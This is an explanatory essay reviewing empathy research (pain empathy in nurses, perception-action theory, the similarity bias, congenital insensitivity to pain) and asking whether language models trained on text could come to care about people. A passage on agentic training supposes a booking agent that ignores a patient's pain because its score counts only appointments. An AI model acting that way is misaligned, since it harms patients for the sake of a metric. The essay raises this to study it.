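# Can training on human language replace bodily likeness as a source of AI care for people?

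## Bodily likeness, empathy and how language models are trained

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of human writing and produce new writing. People talk to them about illness, grief and pain, and companies have begun to let them act on people's behalf. It is an open question whether such a program could care what happens to the people it deals with. The question is harder because people sympathise most readily with creatures built like themselves, and a language model usually has no body. However, it has learned from far more human writing about living in a body than anyone could read.

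Suppose a man with a kidney stone tells a nurse that the pain comes in waves from his back to his groin, that no position helps and that he has vomited twice. That evening he types the same account to a language model. The nurse and the model both reply that it sounds like a stone, ask about fever and say they are sorry he is going through it. What does the nurse have that the model lacks?

She differs from the model in many ways, which are easy to confuse. She has kidneys, and nerves that would carry the same pain. She may have had a kidney stone herself. She can see that the patient is grey and sweating, while the model gets only his sentences. She and the patient belong to the same species and perhaps the same town, and she gives up part of her evening to help him. Bodily likeness, meaning having a body with the same needs, sensations and ways of being hurt as another being, is only one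 of these differences.

*A scoping review of factors associated with pain empathy* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 studies of nurses and nursing students. Empathy for patients' pain was associated with a nurse's own experience of pain, but also with training, resilience, job satisfaction and, in one study, how visible the patient's pain was. Twenty-three of the studies measured everything at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether having been in pain made anyone more empathic.

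### Cognitive empathy, affective empathy and care

Psychologists have no settled definition of empathy, as *Nearsighted empathy* points out, but they most commonly divide it into two kinds. Cognitive empathy is working out what another being thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling a matching or related emotion in response to another's. Here, care means a disposition to act for another's welfare for its own sake, even when this requires sacrifice.

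Each can occur without the others. A swindler in the next bed may see how desperate the man with the stone is, feel nothing, and offer him a worthless remedy at a high price. A toddler in the waiting room may burst into tears at his groaning without knowing what is wrong or thinking of helping. The man's brother, who has never been ill and cannot picture the pain, may stay calm and pack the wrong things, but still give up his night to drive him in. The brother cares despite having very little of either kind of empathy.

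Affective empathy can get in the way of care. *Moderate similarity leads to empathic concern* (Salles, Fadel and Mograbi, 2023) distinguishes empathic concern, which is directed at the sufferer and tends to lead to helping, from personal distress, which is directed at oneself. Someone in personal distress wants the bad feeling to stop, and can achieve that by leaving the room instead of helping.

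Many psychologists count concern for another's welfare as part of affective empathy, but keeping care separate is useful when the subject is a machine. A nurse at the end of a double shift may no longer feel anything for anyone, yet still ring the pharmacy a third time because a patient's painkiller hasn't arrived. Most people would say that she cares about the patient. If so, we can ask whether a language model cares, in the sense of having the disposition, without deciding whether it feels anything.

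### The perception-action account

The best-known explanation of why likeness matters comes from Preston and de Waal (2003), in *Empathy*, a review of experiments on rats, monkeys, apes and people. On their account, empathy begins when one individual attends to another's state. This activates the same representations of the state and situation that would be active if the observer were in it. Those representations then prime bodily responses, such as a change in heart rate, a facial expression or a readiness to move, unless something inhibits them. When the nurse sees the man clutch his side, her own representations of pain become partly active and her body prepares to wince, though her training may suppress it. As *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* explains the theory, this shared activation can help an observer recognise the emotion and choose a response even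 if it stays below the level of feeling.

Likeness matters because the observer can draw only on her own representations. The more the other's body and movements overlap with these stored representations, the more strongly seeing them activates the representations. A monkey moving its forelimb should therefore affect a human observer more than a mouse doing so, and a mouse more than a lizard. Past experience strengthens the response in the same way. Rats and monkeys that had received electric shocks themselves reacted more strongly when another animal received them.

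Preston and de Waal describe a monkey experiment that bears directly on care. Rhesus monkeys had learned to pull two chains for food. The experimenters then rigged the chain with the larger reward so that pulling it also shocked another monkey that they could see. Two-thirds of the animals came to prefer the other chain, though it gave half as much food. One of the rest stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve. In related work, monkeys that would act to spare another monkey did nothing for a shocked rat or a thrashing monkey puppet. In a different experiment, a rat watching another rat take shocks could have ended them by pressing a bar, but it went to the far corner and crouched there, apparently in distress.

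The account does not strictly require likeness. Familiarity can stand in for it, as when family pets approached to console an adult who was pretending to be upset. Hearing about a misfortune can also start the empathic process, even when the sufferer is absent. Preston and de Waal also allow that a person can understand another accurately, or help, by reasoning alone and without any matching state. But the dog and the listener each have pains of their own that a whimper or a story can activate, and a language model that knows people only through text may have nothing that plays that part. A brief reply, *Similarity versus familiarity* (2003), argues that the account conflates being like someone with knowing them well, and that the two produce different kinds of empathy. The distinction matters here because a model could come to know people very well without being much like them.

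### The similarity bias

People tend to empathise more with beings like themselves, a tendency called the similarity bias. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) measured it across 52 species in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*. In an online survey, 3,500 people each saw 22 pairs of photographs. Some chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better, and others chose which one they would save if both were about to die. A species' probability of being chosen ranged from 0.91 to 0.12 on the first question and from 0.79 to 0.08 on the second. Both probabilities were lower for species whose ancestors diverged from ours longer ago, levelling off at around 600 million years, and the two scores correlated at 0.87 across species. Participants were only choosing between photographs, and nobody checked whether those who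 felt they understood an animal really did.

People wanted to save the oak far more, and the tick far less, than their sense of understanding each would predict. Compassion also fell more slowly with evolutionary distance than the sense of understanding did. The bias doesn't seem to be fixed, either. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, argues that people often feel more compassion for octopuses or bees once they have learned about the animals' intelligence or cooperation. Text can provide this kind of learning, although Ragusa's claim is about human learners.

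### What likeness might be doing

"Likeness increases empathy" could mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for a machine.

Bodily likeness may help people understand one another. A person who has been in severe pain knows without being told that it makes it hard to think about anything else, and can use this to guess what the man with the stone needs. But past experience is a less reliable guide than it sounds. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) reviews evidence that people remember that an experience was dreadful, and how it ranked against others, but cannot call up the feeling once it is over. They therefore underestimate how strongly that feeling drives someone who has it now.

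Likeness may also mark someone as a member of our own group, and group membership sometimes doesn't depend on the body. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which Chinese and Caucasian participants watched faces being pricked with a needle or touched with a cotton swab. A region that responds both to one's own pain and to the sight of another's became more active when the needle went into a face of the viewer's own group. It showed no such increase for the other group, though a needle hurts people in both. *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group* reports that even arbitrary teams affect this racial bias.

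The experiment by Salles and colleagues points the same way. They showed 87 students a film of a weightlifter breaking his arm. One group had first watched a documentary about his training, and another had watched the same documentary edited so that he came from their own country. A third group had seen only Olympic trivia and met him as "Competitor 47". Both documentary groups showed more sadness in their faces, which the researchers took as a sign of concern. Disgust, their sign of personal distress, was lower in the first group than among those who saw the trivia, but among his supposed compatriots it was just as high as in the trivia group. The athlete's body was the same throughout, so bodily likeness cannot explain the differences. (The trivia group also knew nothing about him, so the design mixes similarity with familiarity.)

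Finally, likeness may make the other's distress matter, by giving the observer a reason to act. Coupling, which means making another agent's distress count directly in one's own motivation, is one way to do this. The monkeys at the chains behaved as if another monkey's shock were bad for them too. In people, having the template does not guarantee this response. Ruttan and colleagues went to a "polar plunge" near Chicago, where people jump into icy water, and had 54 participants read about a man named Pat who signed up, stood shivering in his trunks and went home dry. Those who had already taken the plunge judged him more harshly than those still waiting, even though they knew the cold at first hand and had joined the same event. Other experiments in the series suggest that this happens because an ordeal looks easier once one has survived it. Experience usually raises sympathy for people who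 are going through the same thing. In this research it also raised people's opinion of somebody who coped, and the harsher judgments were of those who failed. A nurse who kept working through her own kidney stone might therefore understand the patient perfectly and still wonder why he is making such a fuss.

So there are three separate questions: whether text can give a system a template of suffering, whether it can lead the system to treat people as its own kind, and whether it can make the system take their distress into account when it acts. Answering yes to one does not answer the other two.

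### How developers make a language model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The developers' software then computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a patient wrote "the pain comes in waves" and the model gave "waves" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; at 0.01, it is about 4.6. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

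Although the training procedure doesn't mention pain or people, it can reward a system for keeping track of whether a patient has had his morphine yet, because a system that does so will better predict the next line of his diary. The essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* argues more generally that a system can acquire a capacity because that capacity helps it meet a different training objective. The essay also stresses a contrast with humans, who predict sensations, movements and the internal states that keep a body alive, and who can have experiences without first putting them into words.

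A pretrained model will continue almost any text in the appropriate voice, including that of a frightened patient, a brisk surgeon or a villain. A character that a model can simulate in this way is a persona. Post-training is the later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers typically show the model examples of good conversations, then have people or other models compare its answers, and adjust it to make the preferred kind more probable. What users meet afterwards is mostly one persona, the helpful assistant. (According to the persona selection model, one hypothesis about this stage, post-training mainly picks out and refines a character that the model could already play.)

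Many models also go through agentic reinforcement learning, which usually counts as part of post-training but teaches differently. The model receives a task and some tools, for instance a hospital's backlog of appointments and access to its booking system. It issues a command, reads the result and issues another, perhaps hundreds of times. At the end, a program or a judge scores the outcome, and training makes the sequences of actions that scored well more likely. No step has to resemble anything a person wrote. If the score counts only the appointments booked, the man's pain has no effect on it. The designers would have to decide to include it.

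### Shallow representations and the two positions

Critics often call what a model learns about suffering during training shallow, a word that needs a testable definition. Here, a representation of suffering is shallow if it lets a system describe and predict suffering but does not guide the system's actions when acting on it requires a sacrifice, when no one has prompted the system to do so, or when the situation is unfamiliar.

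One test sets the person's welfare against something the system's training favours. The booking agent finds that the man's appointment is three weeks away and that moving it up would lower its score. Another test checks whether the model responds to suffering when nobody has raised it as the topic. The man asks for help with an email to his manager and mentions that he now has a fever, which can be an emergency in someone with a kidney stone. The model may bring up the fever or only correct his grammar. The remaining test uses cases unlike anything in the training text, such as a patient who cannot speak and shows pain in ways peculiar to him, so recalling what people usually say in such situations helps little.

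A system might pass one of these tests and fail another, so shallowness probably comes in degrees. A model may also fail because it lacks medical knowledge, such as what fever means in such a case, whether or not it lacks anything else. Passing the tests doesn't establish care, because a skilled torturer could pass them too. His understanding of suffering guides his actions without prompting and with every new victim, even at some disadvantage to himself. Care also requires that this understanding guide actions towards the other person's welfare.

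There are two opposed views on whether training on text can make a model care about people. One is that human writing brings a model close enough to people to care about them, because a model cannot learn to produce such writing without absorbing much of people's outlook, including what they fear, want and owe one another. A reader commenting on *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* makes part of this argument, saying that the training data express a picture of the world that evolution built into people, so what the model learns may closely approximate that picture.

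The other view is that what a model learns about suffering stays shallow as long as nothing can go badly for the model itself. On this view, care requires vulnerability, meaning exposure to damage that makes it harder to keep oneself going, so some researchers propose building machines that have something of their own to lose. Until then, they would say, a model's words about the kidney stone connect only to other words, not to anything the model has to protect.

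## What text conveys about bodily experience

Bodily likeness may help one being understand another, but a language model would have to get that understanding from text. People write constantly about what causes sensations, what they resemble and what they make people do. A system that predicts text well has to learn these relations, even though the text doesn't contain the sensations themselves.

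### From predicting words to a map of experience

A diary in the training text might describe a kidney stone this way: "The stone moved again last night and I spent two hours pacing". The model has to predict the last word from the ones before it, and the less probability it gives to "pacing", the larger the penalty. Training on many such accounts therefore makes the model assign more probability to pacing, sweating or a trip to hospital after a stone moves. Other texts describe a man doubled up in a taxi before explaining what is wrong with him, and from these the model can learn which situations cause such pain.

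A model also learns which experiences resemble each other through the same process. It stores each word as a long list of numbers, which training adjusts to fit the surrounding text. If two words lead to similar continuations, a change that helps with one will usually help with the other, so their lists become more similar. Accounts of kidney stones and labour both mention waves, sweating and being unable to talk, whereas accounts of sunburn mention cool showers and loose shirts. The model should therefore represent the pain of a stone as closer to labour than to sunburn, even if no writer compared the three. It can also use people's reactions to distinguish pains that writers call by the same name. Kidney stones and a burst appendix are both described as agony, but someone with a stone can't keep still, while someone with a burst appendix tries not to move.

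The result is something like a map that places each experience relative to the others, although the model has had none of them. In the essay *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes telling LaMDA, an early chatbot, that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and it broke. LaMDA asked whether it had cut him, and when he asked what had broken, it named the bottle. When he wrote instead that he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball, it named the violin. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the answer has to come from information about what breaks what, and the question about the cut from information about glass and skin. One conversation chosen by a researcher is weak evidence, but there is also some evidence from models' internal representations. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes work by Ilharco and colleagues, who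 tried to translate a text model's representations of concrete words into those of a system trained on images, and found that the two structures partly matched.

### Colour, pitch and taste

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models can reproduce people's judgments of how similar sensory stimuli are. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written specifications of two stimuli, such as web colour codes, and asked them to rate how similar the two were. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers for every pair and correlated the averages with people's ratings of the same stimuli. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated.

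| Sense | Stimuli | Best correlation with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.90 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | not reported |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 (GPT-4) | not reported |
| Speech sounds | 16 consonants | 0.57 (GPT-4) | 0.46 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | not reported |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | not reported |

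When the researchers converted GPT-4's colour ratings into distances and plotted them, the result was the familiar colour wheel. GPT-3's ratings of tones formed a spiral in which notes an octave apart sat close together, as they do for Western listeners.

The highest correlations may somewhat overstate the models' abilities. A web colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so arithmetic on the code could partly explain the colour result. When asked to explain its pitch ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios, which any book on music theory covers. Four of the six human datasets were also old enough to have been in the training text. The consonant result is harder to explain in these ways, because the researchers collected those ratings themselves, and the correlation of 0.57 is at least as high as the agreement between two halves of the human group. The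 researchers had no measure of human agreement for taste and timbre, so it is unclear whether the lower correlations there come from the models or from noisy human data. Pain was not among the six senses tested, and it has no equivalent of a colour code.

Text also conveys how a particular community divides up what it perceives. Russian has separate basic words for darker and lighter blue. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes for 330 colours and asked it to name them. In Russian, it separated the two blues roughly where Russian speakers do. In English, its names agreed with people's less than two groups of English speakers agreed with each other. It called 46 colours turquoise, while people mostly chose that name for only 15.

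### Colour without sight

People blind from birth are in a similar position with colour. Marjieh and colleagues take their findings as support for research suggesting that these people can gain a rich understanding of colour through language. Agüera y Arcas makes the same comparison with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and so had at most a toddler's experience of colour. In 1929 she wrote that she had "a color scheme that is my own". Pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze, and yellow of the sun and abundance. A sighted reader would recognise most of these associations.

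Her scheme departs from a sighted person's in places, though. She had two reds, the red of warm blood in a healthy body and the red of hell and hate, and she distinguished them by what they stood for, where a sighted person would distinguish scarlet from crimson by looking. Coolness brought out smells that made her think of green. The passage doesn't mention which colours look alike, for instance that orange lies between red and yellow. She could have learned that from a book, as GPT-4 presumably did, but no book would have let her pick the ripe tomato out of a bowl by its colour. A text-only model is similarly placed with the man who has the kidney stone. It may contain a good account of what a grey, sweating face means and still have no way to notice his. (For suffering itself, people born unable to feel pain are a closer parallel than the blind.)

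### Where agreement falls off

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 English words. They used two large collections of human ratings and put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven questions asked about qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting something is, or how good or bad. Six asked how much people experience it through a given sense, including interoception (sensation from inside the body). Five asked how much people experience it by using a given body part, such as the hand or torso.

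At first the models kept answering that they had no biological body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience". The change was sensible, but it means the study measures what the models can report about people and gives no information about any experience of their own.

GPT-4's ratings of whether a word names something good or bad correlated with people's at 0.93, and those of the weakest model, PaLM, at 0.78. GPT-4's correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for use of the hand and arm. To judge the size of these gaps, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agree with each other. The four models reached that level in 16 of 28 comparisons on general questions, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement.

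All six of those successes were GPT-4's. According to an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), its four successes on the senses were touch, sight, taste and interoception. Interoception, the sensing of the body's interior, matters most here because it includes hunger, nausea and much of pain. But a model can rate "nausea" highly for interoception without being able to predict how a particular nauseous person will feel in an hour, so agreement on the ratings is only a small part of understanding someone who is ill.

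### What writing leaves out

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why movement is hardest to learn from text. One is that people describe movements less often than other aspects of things, so the text contains less to learn from. The other is that concepts of movement depend more heavily on having moved. To support the second, they note that damage to the brain's motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words.

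The first explanation fits a general habit, since writers seldom record what readers already know from having bodies. The man with the stone may write that he paced all night, but he won't write that he kept one hand on the wall, held his breath before each turn or stopped noticing that his feet were cold. Human readers fill in these details, but a model isn't penalized in training for failing to predict words that nobody wrote. Some texts do spell out such details. Nursing manuals explain how to turn a patient in bed, and people learning to walk again after an injury often describe every step, so the written record probably has larger gaps for some bodily experiences than for others.

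Time also distorts the record. Hardly anyone writes during the worst of a kidney stone, so most accounts come afterwards. The review by Ruttan and colleagues suggests that by then people tend to underestimate how strongly they felt. A model that learns from such accounts may reproduce this underestimate.

If the problem is missing text, adding the right text should help, and one experiment suggests that it does. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's sensory and movement ratings of words. They then compared how the model's ratings and people's ratings arranged words relative to one another. On English words, the correlation between the two arrangements rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 in English, so the model wasn't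 simply memorising scores for English words. A version trained only on sensory ratings also improved on movement.

The model improved without having a body, but the people who supplied the ratings had bodies and were in effect writing down what they normally leave out. The improvement was also narrower than it looks. Another version of the model, trained on sensory ratings in question-and-answer form, barely improved when it had to give ratings directly, and did no better than the untrained model on interoception. The best version may therefore have partly learned how people fill in this kind of questionnaire.

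### What models produce without a prompt

The models in the 2023 and 2025 studies are now old, but *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In an experiment similar to that of Xu and colleagues, the models rated 751 English nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, touch, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. The estimated ceiling is about 0.89, based on how far people agree with each other. Larger models did better, so this gap may well keep shrinking.

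In the other experiments, the models listed associations freely instead of using scales. Researchers had earlier asked people to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", then sorted the answers into categories, including sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and mere word association. Chlapanis and colleagues gave models the same instructions for 293 words and checked whether, for example, the words that led people to list feelings also led models to list them. The best correlation was about 0.37, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97, and a second experiment with 236 words found a similar gap. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer inner states and emotions. Larger models didn't reliably match people better, and the models' answers resembled one another far more than they resembled people's.

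The models could place words on an emotion scale fairly well when they were given one, but emotion came up much less often without it. This bears on whether their representations of suffering are shallow, since one sign of a shallow representation is that it has no effect unless prompted. The evidence is indirect because the words were abstract nouns and nobody was suffering. Post-training may also have taught the models to answer like a dictionary, in which case the lists reflect the assistant's style as much as the underlying representations. *A failure of Imagination* mentions a related result by Lepori and colleagues, from very different material. Language models that read a random walk through an unfamiliar network of states encoded the network's layout in their internal activity but largely failed to use it.

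### Adding images and sound

Many current models learn from pictures as well as text, which might supply part of what a body would. Xu and colleagues found some sign of this when they compared GPT-4, which had trained on images, with GPT-3.5, which had not. GPT-4's advantage was largest on the questions most closely connected with sight, though it also did better on touch. The strength of the connection with sight explained about 70 per cent of the variation in its gains, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. But GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, so the gains may have other causes. In the experiment by Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4 improved on the average of the older models by 0.15 for colour, but also by 0.16 for pitch and for taste, which pictures can hardly explain.

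Comparisons between a text model and a version of the same model with added vision are more informative, but their results conflict. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, compared Llama models with their vision counterparts on text-only input. The vision models rated the concreteness of words more like people do. But *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) reports that on one test of sensory knowledge, the early text model BERT scored 72 and its visual version 64. On the same test, the text model Qwen-7B scored 61.3 and two vision models built on it scored 58.7 and 61.6. Results from brain activity are also mixed. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which vision models matched people's brain responses better in one comparison and text-only models did in another.

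Models that process sound still don't judge it as people do. People tend to agree on which speech sounds seem round and which seem pointed, and *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether eight speech models make the same judgements. The best reached barely half of the human ceiling, and the models didn't rely on the acoustic features that people use. Added senses help in some places, mostly with things one can see, but they haven't closed the gap between models and people. The strongest models in *The Grounding Gap* accept images, yet they fell short of people on ratings and far short on free lists. Images also show only the outward signs of pain, such as a man clutching his side.

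### Human-like representations and human values

Suppose that a model did arrange experiences and actions much as people do. Would that bring it any closer to caring? Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, argue that it would at least make people's values easier to learn. Their reasoning is that a learner with feedback on a few actions has to guess about the rest from similarity. In the simplest case, the learner has a person's scores for two actions, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and must predict the score of a third. Suppose the new action resembles each of the other two to degree *c*, they resemble each other to degree *p*, and every action's similarity to itself is 1. The prediction is then

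*c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*)

Suppose the person rates both mocking and ignoring a patient in pain at −40, where 0 is neutral, and *p* is 0.6. The new action is withholding the patient's painkiller until the paperwork is done. A learner that sees this as the person does, with *c* at 0.8, predicts −40. A learner that sees it mainly as office routine, with *c* at 0.2, predicts −10. The second learner might have to withhold painkillers quite a few times before it learned how bad the person thinks this is.

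Wynn and colleagues tested the idea on 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver. One group of 200 people judged how similar the actions were. Another 200 rated them on ten scales, including morality, fairness and compassion, with 20 people for each scale. The researchers then collected similarity judgements from 20 language models and gave each model's judgements to a simple learning program. The program made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received a score after each one. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

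Programs that used more human-like similarities generally did better. For compassion, the correlation between how human-like the similarities were and the average score on the unseen actions was 0.53. While still learning, these programs made slightly more choices that people rated below 50 for compassion, but the researchers found that such extra choices tended to fall just below 50 and that far fewer choices were very bad. A check using a program that judged similarity by the length of the description, an absurd measure, confirmed that the content mattered. On the unseen actions, that program chose something rated below 50 for compassion 562 times in 1,000, compared with 410 when using people's own similarity judgements. Even 410 is high, perhaps because few of the 50 actions were compassionate at all.

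The experiment's conditions were very different from those of a deployed assistant. All 50 actions came from a collection of examples about justice, the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the similarities stayed fixed throughout. Even the most human-like set of similarities, from GPT-4, correlated with people's judgements at only 0.40. When the researchers let nine language models make the choices themselves, most made almost no immoral ones, so there was little for similarity to explain, and its correlation with the average score fell to 0.1. Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient.

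The formula also shows why human-like similarities aren't sufficient. The scores *y*₁ and *y*₂ come from outside, here from experimenters who chose to reward compassion. If the experimenters reversed every score, so that cruelty ranked highest, each prediction would change sign, and the same similarities would help the program find the cruellest action. An accurate representation of suffering makes a system competent, but a swindler needs that competence as much as a nurse does, and the representation doesn't supply a motive to help.

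## People who respond to pain they have never felt

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. Touch, warmth and most other senses work normally, but a cut or a broken bone doesn't hurt them. The condition offers a rough test of whether concern for someone in pain depends on having been in pain oneself. According to the perception-action account, people respond to another's pain by drawing on their own experience of pain, which people with this condition lack.

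*The Stuff of Superheroes*, a doctor's book chapter published by Macmillan, describes Paul, a 34-year-old man with a genetic fault that stops signals from his injuries from reaching his brain. He has broken bones hundreds of times. He says he finds it hard to show empathy for people in pain, because "it is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself". But he has lost several relatives and says he knows grief as well as anyone. Paul's account suggests that lacking a sensation makes it harder to empathise with people who feel it, but has little effect on empathy otherwise. However, he is one man describing himself, and he may judge other people's pain better or worse than he thinks.

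### Judging pain from words, faces and accidents

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared people like Paul with people who feel pain normally. Participants heard descriptions of various situations and rated how painful each would be. The patients' ratings did not differ from the other group's. Participants also looked at faces, and the patients were about as likely as the other group to conclude that a person was in pain.

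The patients did differ from the comparison group when they watched video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted. They rated these events as significantly less painful and had weaker unpleasant feelings while watching. Their ratings also varied more from person to person.

The result with spoken descriptions gives some support to the view that language can stand in for experience. The patients couldn't have learned from their own injuries that a burn hurts more than a scratch, so they must have learned it from what other people said and did. But when they watched video clips in which nobody winced or cried out, they underrated the pain, even though they knew in the abstract how much such things hurt. The filmed events may also have been harder to judge than the described ones, which would explain part of the gap. A nurse with this condition would probably do well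 with the man with the kidney stone, who groans and tells her where it hurts, but she might do worse with a silent patient whose hand has just been shut in a door.

Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy as a general trait also judged other people's pain to be greater, both from faces and from the clips. The comparison group showed no such relation. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people can empathize with pain without having felt it normally, but that they may badly underestimate it unless they are empathic enough to compensate. This reading is plausible, but the patients' ratings of the clips varied a lot, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

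### What brain scans add

Danziger's team later scanned the brains of 13 people with the condition and 13 without it while they watched body parts being injured and faces showing pain (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*). In both groups, the sight activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that usually also respond to one's own pain. Danziger said in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* that he had expected "a huge difference between the two groups".

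Many researchers had taken activity in these regions as a sign that observers re-create another person's pain in their own pain system. The patients can't have been doing that. Danziger and colleagues suggest that the activity instead reflects how upsetting the scene is, which would fit evidence that grief and social exclusion activate the same regions. The patients may have been drawing on their own emotional pain.

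Cocks, in *hard to ignore*, quotes a study in which researchers pressed on the skin of people with the condition hard enough to hurt anyone else. The patients felt no pain, but the brain regions that normally respond to painful stimuli were as active as in the comparison group. If these regions can be active in someone who isn't in pain, their activity in an observer doesn't show that the observer shares another person's pain, whether or not the observer has the condition.

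In the comparison group, but not in the patients, more activity in the two regions went with more physical arousal. In the patients alone, higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline brain areas that help with taking another person's perspective. Danziger described the process as "far from automatic". So the patients may have arrived at a similar response by thinking about what the other person was going through. With 13 patients, though, any relation between empathy scores and brain activity is uncertain.

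*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* also mentions the possibility that a brain growing up without pain signals may develop differently. In that case, the patients would show what a person can develop over a lifetime without pain, but not what happens when someone who has relied on pain loses it.

People born without a limb offer a related test, since they can watch an injury to a body part they have never had. According to research discussed in *Pain suffering and the self*, the sight activates only regions involved in emotional empathy, such as the anterior insula, and these people understand the other's pain by inference. In *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*, Gu, Gao and colleagues argue, using evidence from patients with brain damage, that perceiving others' pain requires the anterior insula. Together, these findings could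 mean that a person needs some way of registering that an event is bad, but that physical pain need not have created it.

### When another body reacts differently

The nurse's own reactions can also mislead her if she wrongly assumes that her patient's body works like hers. In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2010) showed 23 volunteers photographs of hands being pricked with a needle or touched with a cotton bud. As a cover story, they said that some of the hands belonged to patients with a rare neurological disease, for whom a soft touch hurt and a needle felt like only a touch, and that the other patients reacted in the usual way. A scanner recorded the volunteers' brain activity while they imagined what each patient felt.

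The volunteers could imagine fairly easily that a cotton bud hurt. Doing so activated the insula and cingulate cortex much as imagining a needle hurting an ordinary patient did, and they rated the pain no differently. Lamm and colleagues had expected that responding to the unusual patients would take extra mental control here too, but they found no sign of it. They suggest that a cotton bud means little to most people, so the volunteers had no strong reaction of their own to interfere.

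The volunteers found it much harder to judge what a patient felt when a needle didn't hurt. Asked whether a facial expression matched the patient's feeling, they were wrong 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent or less in the other conditions. They answered more slowly and felt more personal distress than when an ordinary patient was touched with a cotton bud, which was equally painless. They also rated the needle as slightly painful despite being told it was painless. Their brains showed more activity in an area that helps people distinguish themselves from others and in another that helps them suppress a habitual response. Activity in the second area rose more in volunteers who described themselves as good at taking other people's perspectives.

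This only partly separates understanding from bodily likeness, because all the volunteers knew what pain was. They only had to connect it with a new cause, whereas Danziger's patients had to understand a feeling they had never had. The unusual patients were also fictional, and the experimenters explained in advance exactly what hurt them. Real differences are less clear-cut. In *Understanding Empathy Toward Dissimilar Others in Challenging Everyday Interactions*, Watanabe and Kuruma (2025) showed people without disabilities videos of stroke patients who were paralysed on one side. The viewers had stronger negative feelings when a patient grasped something with the affected hand than with the other one. But someone who has lived with a weak hand for years may think nothing of picking up a bottle with it, so an observer's stronger feeling isn't necessarily more accurate.

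A language model has no pain of its own to suppress, which could be an advantage with unusual patients. But its training text mostly describes ordinary bodies and repeatedly describes needles as painful. A model might therefore make the volunteers' mistake for a different reason, by giving the usual answer when the patient is an exception.

### Dulling one's own pain

The evidence so far suggests that people can respond to pain they have never felt. The best evidence against this comes from experiments in which researchers temporarily change how much pain a person feels and then test whether the person's empathy changes too.

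Rütgen and colleagues (2015) gave people a drug-free pill that they believed was a strong painkiller. According to *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm, 2026), the pill reduced the pain that participants felt from electric shocks. It also led them to rate another person's shocks as less painful and less unpleasant to watch. Placebo pain relief works partly through opioids that the body makes, so the researchers then gave some participants naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. This largely removed the pill's effects on both pain and empathy. Feeling pain and empathising with another person's pain therefore seem to depend on some of the same chemistry.

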